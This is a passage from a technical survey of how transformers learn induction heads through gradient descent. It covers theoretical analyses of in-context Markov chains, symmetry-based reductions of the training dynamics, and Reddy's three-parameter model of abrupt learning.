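*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies a task that includes the in-context Markov chain as a special case. Each token has at most one parent, an earlier token that sets its probability distribution. The pattern of parents is the same in every training sequence, but each sequence has a new transition matrix. The sequence is a Markov chain if every token's parent is the one just before it, and a list of pairs if only the tokens at even positions have parents. The last token is a uniformly random state, and the network must predict its successor.

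They first trained two-layer disentangled transformers with one head per layer. The weights stayed small except in three blocks. A first-layer block that scores pairs of positions converged to the pattern of parents, and the blocks for matching tokens and for the output converged to the identity. For the proof, they fixed the output block and trained only the position scores $A^{(1)}$ and the matching matrix $A^{(2)}$. They used the cross-entropy loss, adding a small constant to each predicted probability to keep the loss finite.

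At the start $A^{(1)}$ is zero, so the first layer attends evenly, and $A^{(2)}$ is a small positive multiple of the identity. Training first updates $A^{(1)}$ alone and then $A^{(2)}$ alone. During the first stage, how fast position $i$'s score for position $j$ grows, compared with its scores for other positions, depends on

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\sum_{a,b} \frac{P_{ab}}{\pi_b}\,\Pr(z_j = a,\, z_i = b)\right] - 1,$$

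where $\pi$ is the stationary distribution of $P$. When $j$ is the parent of $i$, this quantity is the $\chi^2$-mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of dependence that is zero only if they are independent. Every other earlier token is related to $z_i$ only through the parent. By the data processing inequality, such an indirect relation can't carry more information than the direct one, and Nichani and colleagues use this to show that $g_{ij}$ is largest at the parent. The parent's score therefore grows fastest and keeps its lead until it has nearly all the attention.

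For the two-state chains of the previous section, whose states repeat with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the formula for a token $m$ steps back reduces to the average of $\lambda^{m+1}$, where $\lambda = a + b - 1$. If $a$ and $b$ are uniform between 0 and 1, the values for distances one to five are 0.167, 0, 0.067, 0 and 0.036. The preceding token clearly has the largest value, and the values show the same useless preference for odd distances that Edelman and colleagues found in their minimal model and their transformers.

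In the second stage, the matching matrix grows along the identity until its strength is of order $\log T$, where $T$ is the length of the Markov chain. The final loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant times $\log T / T^{c\gamma}$. Here $c$ is a constant, and every transition probability is at least $\gamma$ divided by the number of states. If some transitions are very rare, $\gamma$ must be small and the guarantee is weak.

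A further theorem shows that the trained network also predicts well on any single transition matrix that respects this bound, even one that would be rare in training, so it has learned a way of counting and not just the typical chains. Both results need a long context and a small alphabet, whereas the three-step theorem of Bietti and colleagues needs a vocabulary much larger than the context.

### Choosing which tokens to match

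*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies chains in which each token depends on several earlier tokens, called its parents. Different first-layer heads must copy different parents, but heads that start out identical receive identical gradients and so stay identical. To avoid this, the paper initializes each first-layer head with a clear preference for tokens at a different distance back.

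Between the two attention layers sits a feed-forward layer with normalization. It allows the network to compare histories through the score

$$a \sum_{\mathcal S} p_{\mathcal S} \prod_{h \in \mathcal S} \langle v_s^{(h)}, v_{T+1}^{(h)} \rangle,$$

where $v_s^{(h)}$ is what head $h$ has copied to position $s$, position $T+1$ is the one to be predicted, and $\mathcal S$ runs over small sets of heads. Once the heads copy cleanly, the product is 1 if every token in the set matches and 0 otherwise. Each set thus stands for a rule about which distances must agree. The shares $p_{\mathcal S}$ add up to one, and $a$ is the matching strength.

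Training on the cross-entropy loss has three stages. The feed-forward layer learns the shares, then the first-layer heads sharpen, and finally $a$ grows. Chen and colleagues prove that one set comes to dominate exponentially fast in the first of these stages. It is the set with the largest value of a modified $\chi^2$-mutual information, which multiplies the usual measure by the probability of the history being matched. If all histories are equally common and there are $k$ states,

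$$\log \tilde I(\mathcal S) = \log I(\mathcal S) - |\mathcal S| \log k .$$

Matching one more token is worthwhile only if it multiplies the information by more than $k$. This penalty makes sense because longer histories recur less often, leaving fewer examples to average. As a result, training may settle on only some of the true parents, so the trained network may not compute the full n-gram rule.

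The heads sharpen more slowly, and the remaining error falls roughly as $1/t$. The matching strength then rises, quickly at first and slowly later, until it reaches $(\log T)/8$. At the end, the network's output differs from exact matching on the chosen set by at most order $T^{-1/8}$. This guarantee is loose, since $T^{-1/8}$ is still 0.42 for 1,000 tokens.

In a simulation, the network did much better than this bound requires. It had three heads and a context of 100 tokens, and each token in the chain depended on the previous two. The set containing the two correct distances became dominant within a few epochs, the two corresponding heads sharpened, and the third head hardly changed.

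### A switch from a fixed rule to an induction head

The trigger task showed that a network may have to learn a fixed rule and an induction head at the same time. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Implement Induction Heads*, a paper they later retitled *How Transformers Get Rich*, calculate how training moves from one to the other. Their tokens are independent Gaussian numbers instead of symbols, and the network has to output two numbers:

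$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\, x_{T-2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1+\rho} \sum_{s} \operatorname{softmax}_s\left(w^2\, x_T\, x_{s-1}\right) x_s .$$

One of the two targets is a 4-gram rule that copies the token two places before the current one. The other is the output of an induction head with a fixed matching strength, and $\rho$ sets their relative size.

The transformer has six trainable parameters, all starting at the same small value $\sigma$. A first-layer head has one parameter, which sets how strongly it favors recent positions. In the second layer, one head uses only positions and the other uses only content. The loss is the squared error. Training the first layer alone drives its parameter to infinity, which turns the head into a perfect previous-token head. The theorem about the switch covers the next stage, when all the second-layer parameters train together.

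The 4-gram rule comes first. In a time that doesn't depend on the context length, its part of the loss falls by at least 99%, while the induction part keeps at least 99% of its initial value. A plateau follows, and its length is of order

$$\frac{(1+\rho)^2\, T \log(1/\sigma)}{w^2} .$$

Wang and colleagues trace the delay to two causes. The positional score is linear in its weight, so that weight starts changing immediately. The content score contains the product of a query weight and a key weight, which stay equal throughout training. The gradient for each is proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially from their initial value $\sigma$ and remain negligible for a long time. This growth looks like a plateau followed by a jump, although the growth rate hardly changes.

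The other cause is the size of the targets. The induction head averages many independent numbers, so its target is small, and it contributes about $1/T$ as much to the loss as the 4-gram rule does when $\rho = 1$. In the plotted run, with 1,000 tokens, the abrupt improvement therefore affects only about a thousandth of the initial loss. It is easy to see in the induction part of the loss alone but hardly visible in the total.

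The theorem gives the same order of magnitude for the times at which the jump starts and ends, so it doesn't directly show how abrupt the jump is. Because the growth is exponential, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the wait, but the rise takes about as long as before. The jump is therefore abrupt only relative to the wait, and the ratio of the wait to the rise increases only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink.

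### Symmetry and 19 dimensions

Muşat and colleagues do not divide training into stages. They use a version of the item-label task with $N$ pairs. Items, labels and positions are random vectors of length $D$, drawn anew for each sequence. A label's position vector is its item's position vector with the two halves swapped, so the network can learn which label belongs to which item. The network is a disentangled transformer with two single-head attention layers and a linear output. Its three trainable matrices have $4D^2$, $16D^2$ and $8D^2$ entries, or $28D^2$ in total. All entries start at zero, and the loss is the squared error.

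The symmetry argument uses the fact that the data have no preferred direction. Let $G$ be the expected gradient for a block of weights that compares one item vector with another. Rotating all items and labels by the same orthogonal matrix $E$ doesn't change the distribution of the data, so $G$ must stay the same. The rotation also turns the gradient into $E G E^\top$. Therefore

$$G = E\, G\, E^\top \quad \text{for every orthogonal } E .$$

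If $E$ flips the sign of one coordinate, the equation forces every off-diagonal entry involving that coordinate to equal its own negative, so these entries are zero. If $E$ swaps two coordinates, the equation forces their diagonal entries to be equal. The gradient is therefore a multiple of the identity.

A block that compares items with positions must be zero, because flipping the sign of all the position vectors negates its gradient. The gradient of a block that compares positions with positions has two free coefficients, one for the identity and one for the matrix $M$ that swaps the halves.

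There are 3 of these numbers for the first attention layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output, or 19 in total. The argument requires the current weights to have the same form as the gradient. Zero matrices have this form, and adding a gradient of that form preserves it, so weights that start at zero keep it throughout training, for any step size and however strongly the layers interact. With $D = 32$, the model has 28,672 trainable weights, but training moves them along only 19 directions.

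Only three of the 19 numbers become large in experiments: the previous-token strength $\alpha$ (which makes each label attend to its item), the matching strength $\beta$ and the readout strength $\gamma$. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero and trained only these three, the loss followed nearly the same curve and fell slightly earlier, so the other 16 don't help the induction head form. The reduction to three dimensions rests on these experiments, since the theorem only proves the reduction to 19.

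### How long the three strengths take

For the timing theorem, Muşat and colleagues train only the three strengths, make all the input vectors orthogonal and of unit length, and always ask for the last pair's label. The last choice simplifies matters because no earlier label can have received a copy of the queried item. The loss then has an exact formula:

$$L = \gamma^2\, \frac{s^2 + 2N - 1}{(s + 2N - 1)^2} - \frac{2\gamma s}{s + 2N - 1} + 1, \qquad s = \exp\left(\beta\, \frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha + 2N - 2}\right).$$

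The fraction inside the exponential is the share of the last label's attention that goes to its own item. The query attends to the correct label $s$ times as much as to any other position.

They define a strength as having emerged when it first exceeds 1/2. They prove that for large $N$ the readout emerges first, in a time of order $N$, followed by matching and then previous-token attention, both in times of order $N^2$. An untrained network averages the whole context, and the right label makes up about $1/(2N)$ of that average, so increasing the readout strength improves the prediction slightly, with a gradient of order $1/N$. The gradient for the matching strength is of order $1/N^2$ because it has a second factor of about $1/(2N)$, the fraction of the queried item that the first layer has copied to its label. The previous-token strength emerges after the other two because a better copy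 doesn't improve the prediction until the second layer uses it.

The theorem gives only orders of magnitude, but the gradients also yield the constants. At the start $d\gamma/dt$ is close to $(1-\gamma)/N$. Once $\gamma$ has settled near 1, and while $e^\alpha$ is still much smaller than $N$,

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \beta\, \frac{d\beta}{dt}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\beta^2}{2}, \qquad t \approx 2N^2 \int_0^{\beta} e^{-u^2/2}\, du .$$

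The integral stays finite however large $\beta$ becomes, so the growth accelerates sharply as $t$ approaches $\sqrt{2\pi}\,N^2$.

| Event, for large $N$ | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Readout strength reaches 1/2 | $0.69\,N$ |
| Matching strength reaches 1/2 | $0.96\,N^2$ |
| Previous-token strength reaches 1/2 | $1.71\,N^2$ |
| Loss collapses | $2.51\,N^2$ |

The last two rows show a weakness in how Muşat and colleagues define the emergence of in-context learning, which they date to the moment when all three strengths exceed 1/2. For $N = 16$, the query's attention to the correct label is then 3.3%, compared with 3.1% at the start, and the loss has barely moved from its plateau value of 0.97. The network becomes useful only when the loss collapses later, but the time to collapse is also proportional to $N^2$, so the quadratic law still holds. This law implies that longer contexts delay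 induction heads, which conflicts with some language-model measurements described in a later section.

### From one task to many

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extended their symmetry argument to a large family of tasks and to attention-only transformers of any size. In each task, the network predicts a token from a list of short blocks of tokens. The family includes item-label pairs, in-context n-grams and chained lookups, in which the result of one search is the query for the next. Some tokens may have fixed partners that the weights can memorize.

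Two symmetries take the place of rotations. Renaming the tokens leaves the data distribution unchanged as long as fixed partners remain partners, and so does shifting the blocks to other positions. The expected gradient must preserve both symmetries, so weights that begin in a particular subspace stay there after every update.

In an attention layer, each direction in this subspace compares two pieces of information, which can come from the original input or from the output of earlier heads. It may test whether two tokens are equal, whether they are fixed partners, or whether one position comes a given number of steps before another. In the output layer, a direction reads out a retrieved token or its partner. For two layers with one head each, the subspace has 28 dimensions. In training, the weights grew mainly along four of them. Three set the strengths of the induction head, and the fourth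 predicts a token's fixed partner directly. The paper also proves how rare tokens and repetition affect the competition between the induction head and direct prediction, which a later section covers.

The theorem proves that the subspace is invariant, meaning that weights that start inside it stay inside. An ordinary random initialization lies outside the subspace, and the theorem doesn't show whether those weights move towards it or away from it. Musat and colleagues observed weights aligning with the subspace during training, which suggests that it attracts them, but they haven't proved this. The theorem also assumes orthonormal embeddings, a single trainable matrix in place of each query-key pair, and fixed value and output matrices inside the heads, though they sketch an extension to trainable value matrices.

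Ma and Sojoudi (2026) apply the same idea to search in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. They train a two-layer transformer to explore a directed graph by following a path until it fails and then backtracking. Their training examples are symmetric under renaming of the graph's nodes, which keeps gradient flow in a low-dimensional family of weights. They prove that the trained network generalizes to new graphs and provide computer-checked versions of their proofs.

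### Three places for the same circuit

A network with more than two layers can build an induction head in several places. With three layers and one head in each, the previous-token head and the matching head can occupy layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained such a network on in-context bigrams. They varied how strongly layer 2 initially matched what layer 1 copied and how strongly layer 3 initially matched what layer 2 copied, and recorded which circuit formed.

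Whether a circuit wins can depend on the initial size of weights it doesn't use, as well as its own. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when the link between those layers started out large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large initial link between layers 1 and 2, which it doesn't use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed both links to start out large, including the one between layers 2 and 3 that its rival uses.

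Musat and colleagues explain this by whether the circuits can share a head. The two circuits that start in layer 1 use the same previous-token head, so they can grow together, and the boundary between their regions is gradual. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the layer 2 head to copy the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs that head to do the matching, so the boundaries around the layer 2 and 3 circuit's region are sharp. A strong link between layers 2 and 3 may help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by holding back the one in layers 1 and 3. The training curves seem to fit this account, but it is an interpretation of the map and doesn't give a formula for predicting which circuit wins.

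### Why the gradient nearly vanishes on a plateau

These analyses each describe one route through training. Varre and colleagues ask a more general question about chains of higher order: at which weight settings does the gradient vanish? Let $f_j$ be the predicted probability of token $j$ and $p_j$ the true one. For any weight $\theta$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j (f_j - p_j)\, \frac{\partial \log f_j}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

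Suppose the network's prediction depends on only part of the information, such as the token frequencies, and is the best prediction given that part. The error $f_j - p_j$ then averages to zero over all cases that share that part. If the derivative of $\log f_j$ is also the same in all those cases, the whole gradient is zero. The network makes systematic errors, but no small change to its weights lets it distinguish the cases where it overestimates $p_j$ from those where it underestimates it.

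Varre and colleagues construct parameter settings that implement each n-gram predictor of lower order than the data. The gradient at these settings approaches zero as sequence length and weight size go to infinity, so in practice the settings are nearly stationary points.

Sequence length matters at the unigram predictor, where both layers attend evenly. The key at position $s$ is then the average of all the tokens up to $s$, and in a long sequence nearly all these averages equal the overall token frequencies. The keys are almost identical, so changing the matching matrix can't make the second layer prefer one position to another. In the calculations above, the preceding token's $1/s$ share of the key eventually starts the matching, but this share shrinks as the sequence grows.

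The bigram predictor on a trigram chain shows why the weights must be large. The first-layer heads attend one position back. If a head gives that position a share $A$ of its attention, the derivative of $A$ with respect to the position's score is $A(1-A)$, which is 0.0099 when $A = 0.99$ and zero when $A = 1$. A small change to the scores therefore brings in hardly any information from two positions back. In the second layer, every position that receives attention has the same copied token, because the layer matches on that token. Changing how the layer compares copied tokens shifts the scores of all these positions equally, and the softmax cancels the shift.

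This explains why the plateaus occur at recognisable predictors, though not every training run has to pass near these points. The time needed to leave a plateau depends on how quickly the tiny remaining gradient reinforces itself. The formulas with $T\log(1/\sigma)$ and $N^2$ give this time for their particular models.

### Which layer learns first

The theorems start from different weights and impose different schedules.

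| Analysis | In place before training | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | Readout, weak matching | Previous-token attention, then matching (imposed) |
| Chen and colleagues | Readout, weak matching, heads leaning towards different distances | Which tokens to match, then copying, then matching strength (imposed) |
| Wang and colleagues | Small positive weights everywhere | Previous-token attention (imposed), then the whole second layer together |
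| Muşat and colleagues | Nothing | Readout, then matching, then previous-token attention (derived) |

In the staged proofs, the training schedule sets the order in which the layers learn. The first layer can learn only if the second layer already makes some use of what the first layer copies. Nichani and colleagues ensure this with the small initial matching matrix. Their first-layer gradient is proportional to the matrix's strength, so the first layer would never start learning if that strength were zero.

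In the equations of Muşat and colleagues, either layer can form first. Setting the readout strength to 1 and freezing the second layer's matching strength at a small value $\beta_0$ makes the first layer's previous-token head form first, in a time of about $2N^2/\beta_0$. For $\beta_0 = 0.1$, that is $20N^2$, about eight times as long as the network needs when all three strengths train together.

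Chen and colleagues defend their three-stage schedule by arguing that the errors shrink at very different rates in the three stages, so they expect the same order when all the weights train together. Their experiments with joint training gave similar final results. However, the rates in the first two stages are both proportional to the matching strength $a$, which the schedule holds at a tiny value of at most order $T^{-3/2}$. The gradient for $a$ has no such factor, so in joint training $a$ should start to grow well before the other two stages finish and speed them both up. Their proof shows convincingly that each part has a gradient towards the right solution, but the gap between the rates is partly due to holding $a$ fixed.

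The derived order matches the three-step theorem of Bietti and colleagues, whose training schedule also runs from the readout back to the first layer. The result of Muşat and colleagues is stronger evidence for this order because they obtain it without imposing it.

Even so, an observer looking at attention maps might reach the opposite conclusion. The three-strength equations imply an exact relation that holds throughout training:

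$$\alpha + \frac{e^\alpha - 1}{2N - 2} = \frac{\beta^2}{2} .$$

For $N = 16$, when the last label gives half of its attention to its own item, the query gives only 12% of its attention to the correct label. By the time the query's share reaches half, the label's share is 81%. The first layer's attention sharpens first, even though the matching strength grows first, because the second layer can't single out the right position until the first layer has marked it clearly. Edelman and colleagues warn against inferring the order of learning from attention maps, and this case illustrates their warning.

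The order may also depend on whether the first layer's output has other uses. On the item-label task, copying the preceding item is useless without matching, so the previous-token head can form only after matching does. In the task of Wang and colleagues, the 4-gram rule also uses the first layer's copies, so the previous-token head is useful before any induction head exists. Ordinary text is probably closer to the second case, since knowing the last two tokens helps to predict common phrases.

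## A three-parameter model of abrupt learning

The proofs in the previous section start from a simplified network and derive how training changes it. Reddy (2024) instead started with an experiment, training a network on the item-label task and measuring what changed when it suddenly improved. Reddy then wrote by hand a much smaller model that changed in the same way. This model is a loss function of three parameters, simple enough to show where the sudden improvement could come from.

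### A slow phase and a jump

The full network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. A sequence consists of eight item-label pairs and a query item, 17 tokens in all. Reddy placed each sequence at a random point among 65 positions, which encourages the network to learn relative distances. A context contains at most eight of the 32 possible labels. To study in-context learning, Reddy trained the network on a mixture in which most sequences (80% in the plotted run) used new item classes with randomly assigned labels, so memorized labels didn't help.

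Accuracy on new classes rose slowly, then jumped to almost 100%. The attention maps showed no clear pattern before the jump, which made the slow rise puzzling. Reddy guessed that the network had learned to pick one of the context's labels at random, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8, and tested this with four progress measures.

| Progress measure | When it rises |
|---|---|
| Probability that the predicted label is one of those in the context | Slow phase |
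| The query's total second-layer attention to the context's labels | Slow phase |
| First-layer attention from a token to the token before it | Jump |
| The query's second-layer attention to the correct label | Jump |

The curves for six random seeds nearly coincided once Reddy aligned them at the moment when accuracy reached 50%.

The last two measures show the same timing in another task. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) trained transformers on sequences of random vectors in which the query is correlated with one earlier vector and the target is a noisy function of the vector after that one. Scores for previous-token and induction attention stayed near chance on the plateau and rose together as the loss dropped. This happened in networks of different depths whenever they solved the task.

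### Reducing the attention layers to two parameters

The regular order in which the four curves change doesn't show which changes are necessary for the others. Reddy therefore replaced both attention layers with a hand-written induction head and kept the classifier. In the head's first layer, one parameter sets the attention score for the preceding position, and every other position scores zero. In the second layer, another parameter multiplies the match between the query and the item that a position has copied. A third parameter lets the query favor labels over items, regardless of which labels and items they are.

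After the same training procedure, the four measures followed curves very similar to those of the full network, although the jump came sooner and shortened the slow phase. Reddy then fixed the third parameter at zero, so that the query could no longer favor labels in general, and the jump still occurred. The induction head therefore does not need the early rise in attention to labels in order to form, even though that rise comes first in the full network.

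Two attention parameters remain, the previous-token strength and the matching strength. Together with the classifier, they also reproduce the training-data effects described in the next section. By this point, the classifier's gradual learning seemed the most likely trigger of the jump, and Reddy reduced it to a single number as well.

### Three nested strengths

Let $L$ be the number of possible labels and $N$ the number in the context, all different. Write $\alpha$ for the previous-token strength, $\beta$ for the matching strength and $\gamma$ for the readout strength, the same letters as in the equations of Muşat and colleagues. (Reddy's letters are different.)

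In the first layer, the correct label pays a share $e^\alpha/(e^\alpha + N)$ of its attention to its own item. The number of tokens competing for this attention depends on the label's position, and Reddy uses the intermediate value $N$ for all of them. The second-layer score of the correct label is $\beta$ times that share:

$$y = \beta\,\frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha + N} .$$

The other $2N$ tokens score zero. After the softmax, the query pays a share $e^y/(e^y + 2N)$ of its attention to the correct label and $1/(e^y + 2N)$ to each of the others. The classifier gives each label a score of $\gamma$ times the attention that label received, apart from a constant that affects all labels equally. The correct label therefore leads any other label in the context by $z$, and any label absent from the context by $z'$:

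$$z = \gamma\,\frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}, \qquad z' = \gamma\,\frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N} .$$

There are $N - 1$ labels of the first kind and $L - N$ of the second, so the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (L-N)\,e^{-z'}\right) .$$

Reddy calls the three strengths nested because each acts through the next. The previous-token strength affects the loss only through $y$, where $\beta$ multiplies it, and $y$ affects the loss only through $z$ and $z'$, where $\gamma$ multiplies it. By the chain rule,

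$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \beta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\,\frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha + N}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\,\frac{\beta N e^\alpha}{(e^\alpha + N)^2},$$

and $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial y$ is proportional to $\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is small. If $\gamma = 0$, neither attention layer has a gradient. If $\beta = 0$, the first layer has none.

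### The gradients for 32 labels

When all three strengths are zero, $z$ and $z'$ are also zero, so the model guesses uniformly among all $L = 32$ labels and the loss is $\log 32 \approx 3.47$. Guessing uniformly among only the $N = 8$ labels in the context would give a loss of $\log 8 \approx 2.08$.

At this starting point only the readout strength has a gradient,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \gamma} = -\frac{L - N}{L\,(2N + 1)} = -\frac{24}{32 \cdot 17} \approx -0.044 .$$

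The gradient is small because the correct label initially receives only 1/17 of the attention. Raising $\gamma$ helps because it favors labels that are present over the 24 that are absent, but it can't separate the correct label from the other seven.

Once $\gamma$ is positive, the gradient for matching is about $-0.0060\,\gamma$. Once $\beta$ is positive too, the gradient for previous-token attention is about $-0.0054\,\beta\gamma$. The table shows gradient descent in very small steps, with the same learning rate for all three strengths. One unit of time is how long a gradient of $-1$ would take to raise a strength by 1.

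| Time | Readout $\gamma$ | Matching $\beta$ | Previous-token $\alpha$ | Attention to correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.9% | 3.47 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6.1% | 3.37 |
| 80 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 6.9% | 3.28 |
| 90 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 8% | 3.19 |
| 95 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 13% | 3.0 |

By time 100 the correct label receives about three quarters of the attention and the loss is below 0.5. The loss falls by less than 0.3 over the first 90 units of time and by more than 2.5 over the next ten.

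Reddy describes this as a cliff in the loss landscape. The readout strength moves the network slowly along a nearly flat region until the attention gradients become large enough to matter. Growth in each parameter then increases the gradients for the others. A larger $\alpha$ gives the correct label a cleaner copy of its item, so $\beta$ has more effect, and sharper attention makes $\gamma$ more useful. The exponentials in the two softmax functions make this feedback much faster as the parameters grow.

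Learning to guess among the context's labels starts the readout's growth, but in the formula the induction head forms before the network has finished learning this strategy. The jump begins at a loss of about 3.2, far above the 2.08 that the strategy would reach if fully learned. With flat attention, $\gamma$ would have to reach about 54 to bring the loss down to 2.2, but the attention layers take over when $\gamma$ is between 4 and 5.

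### When the context contains every label

If $L = N$, every possible label appears in the context exactly once. A guess among the context's labels is then no better than a guess among all labels, and the term with $z'$ disappears from the loss. Near the origin, with $\alpha = 0$ and $N = 8$,

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \log 8 - \frac{7}{8} \cdot \frac{\beta\gamma}{17 \cdot 9} \approx 2.08 - 0.0057\,\beta\gamma .$$

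All three gradients are now zero at the origin. The loss falls if $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have the same sign and rises if their signs differ, so the origin is a saddle point. A network that starts there stays there, and one that starts nearby may leave in either of two directions.

If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both become positive, an induction head forms, but it takes much longer than with $L > N$ because nothing pushes the readout at the start. If both become negative, the head attends least to the correct label and the classifier favors the label that receives the least attention. This kind of prediction by elimination is inefficient because the correct label's lead can't exceed $|\gamma|/16$, whereas a working induction head gives it a lead close to $\gamma$. Reddy describes this route as a slow approach to a suboptimal minimum.

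In the formula, extra labels thus supply the first gradient and give it a direction, since favoring labels that are present requires a positive $\gamma$, which then pushes $\beta$ upward. Reddy confirmed that the full network learned the in-context solution reliably with $L > N$ but not with $L = N$. A later section describes this experiment.

### What the formula omits

Reddy calls the loss phenomenological, meaning its form comes from observed behavior and not from the network's own equations. It contains no sampling noise, and it treats the label vectors as infinite-dimensional, so they don't interfere with one another. It also leaves out the item vectors. These make up about half of what the second layer initially averages, and the real classifier has to learn to ignore them.

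The formula also assumes that only the correct label contains a copy of the queried item. In a real network whose first layer still averages, every token after the queried item receives a copy, and the token just after the correct label receives nearly as much as the label itself. The second layer therefore probably has a much weaker signal for matching than a gradient of $-0.0060\,\gamma$ suggests.

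A more basic worry is that the formula may only redescribe the training curve. Reddy chose the three strengths after seeing what the trained network did, and a formula with nested exponentials easily produces a plateau and a drop, so the resemblance between the curves is weak evidence. The failure at $L = N$ is stronger evidence, because it follows from the form of the loss and the full network might not have shown it. Reddy also points out that the slow phase might be unnecessary in language models that use the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores, since this aligns the readout with the labels from the start. These experiments didn't test that possibility.

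### Deriving the strengths from gradient descent

Muşat and colleagues supplied much of the missing derivation in 2025. They point out that the three strengths that dominate training in their network correspond exactly to Reddy's. Their equations also imply nearly the same link between the two attention layers. In Reddy's formula, dividing the gradient for $\alpha$ by the gradient for $\beta$ and integrating gives

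$$\alpha + \frac{e^\alpha - 1}{N} = \frac{\beta^2}{2} .$$

The relation in the previous section is the same except that it has $2N - 2$ in place of $N$, because the two models count the competing tokens differently.

In the model of Muşat and colleagues, however, the readout always has a gradient at the start, so there is no counterpart to the saddle at $L = N$. Their derivation supports the nesting and the order of learning, but not the role that Reddy gives to absent labels.

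A 2026 theory by Gibson and colleagues, including Reddy, partly revises this account for Markov chains. They used the symmetry between states to reduce a two-layer attention-only transformer to eight numbers plus each layer's positional scores. Training mainly changed two of these, again the previous-token and matching strengths. The readout was no longer a bottleneck, because averaging over the context already gives the unigram prediction, which the network learns to use almost immediately.

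A rough calculation for this model, which replaces sums by their expected values, gives a saddle at the unigram plateau, where the loss depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only through their product. A more careful one finds a weak separate push on each:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N} .$$

Here $N$ is the sequence length, $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$ grows like $\log N$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on how the chains are drawn. The gradient on matching comes from the first layer's uneven averages, as in the three-step calculation of Bietti and colleagues.

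The push on previous-token attention comes from a shortcut, in which part of the first layer's output goes straight to the prediction. In a randomly drawn chain, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to be the state just before the current one, so attending one position back improves the prediction a little even without matching. For ten states and a uniform prior, $F_1$ is about 0.08.

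The strict nesting of Reddy's formula therefore does not hold for Markov chains, since the first layer can start without the second. Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by redrawing the second-to-last state of every sequence, which removes the shortcut but preserves the longer-range statistics. The matching strength still grew linearly with time, but the previous-token strength now grew quadratically instead of linearly, as it should if it depends on matching. In both cases the softmax produced a cliff once the two strengths were of order one.

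### Other accounts of sudden learning

In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) used images to reach a related explanation at about the same time as Reddy. Each image contained two digits and two pictures of clothing, and whether the digits matched determined which picture the network had to classify. The transformers soon learned to classify clothing but chose between the pictures at random, often for hundreds of passes through the data, until some of them suddenly learned to compare the digits.

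During the wait, the first layer's query and key matrices had gradients three to ten times smaller than those of its value matrix. Hoffmann and colleagues traced this to the softmax, which gave the digits small and nearly uniform attention. They tried a variant called NormSoftmax, which divides the attention scores by their actual standard deviation when they vary too little. All ten runs with NormSoftmax learned the task, after 28 passes on average, compared with seven of ten runs with ordinary attention, after an average of 207.

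Hoffmann and colleagues regard the shallow gradients in Reddy's landscape as the same mechanism. The two accounts are consistent. Flat attention makes each layer's effect small, which appears in Reddy's formula as the initial shares of 1/17 and 1/9, and nesting multiplies these small effects.

However, the loss can plateau and then drop suddenly even without a softmax. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) observed this in a one-layer transformer with linear attention, which has no softmax, trained to add neighboring numbers in a list. When they started the network with its final attention weights and embeddings and retrained the rest, the plateau vanished. Starting with the final feed-forward layer instead left a substantial plateau.

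Reddy's formula has the same asymmetry. If attention were perfect from the start, the first readout gradient would be $-31/32$, about 22 times as steep as before, and there would be no plateau. Starting instead with flat attention and a readout strength of 5 would still leave a wait roughly half as long as the one in the table. So most of the difficulty is in the attention layers, even though a slow readout may begin the sequence.

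Two nested attention layers are not necessary either. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analyzed a single layer that has to find the one relevant vector among $T$ vectors of dimension $d$ and apply a fixed linear map to it. If $w$ measures how well the layer has learned the map and $a$ is the extra attention score of the relevant vector, then near the start

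$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1 + a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T} .$$

As in Reddy's formula, attention has no gradient until the readout starts to grow, and then each accelerates the other. An induction head adds a second attention layer to this feedback loop.

The losses in these equations are smooth and the strengths change continuously, so the jump is a period of very fast change, not a true discontinuity. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that formulas for how long learning takes can't distinguish such a crossover from a genuine phase transition. They studied a single layer trained to copy the previous token and varied the number of training sequences. With softmax attention, the best solution switched abruptly from averaging the context to copying at about 300 sequences. With linear attention, copying developed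 gradually as the data increased.

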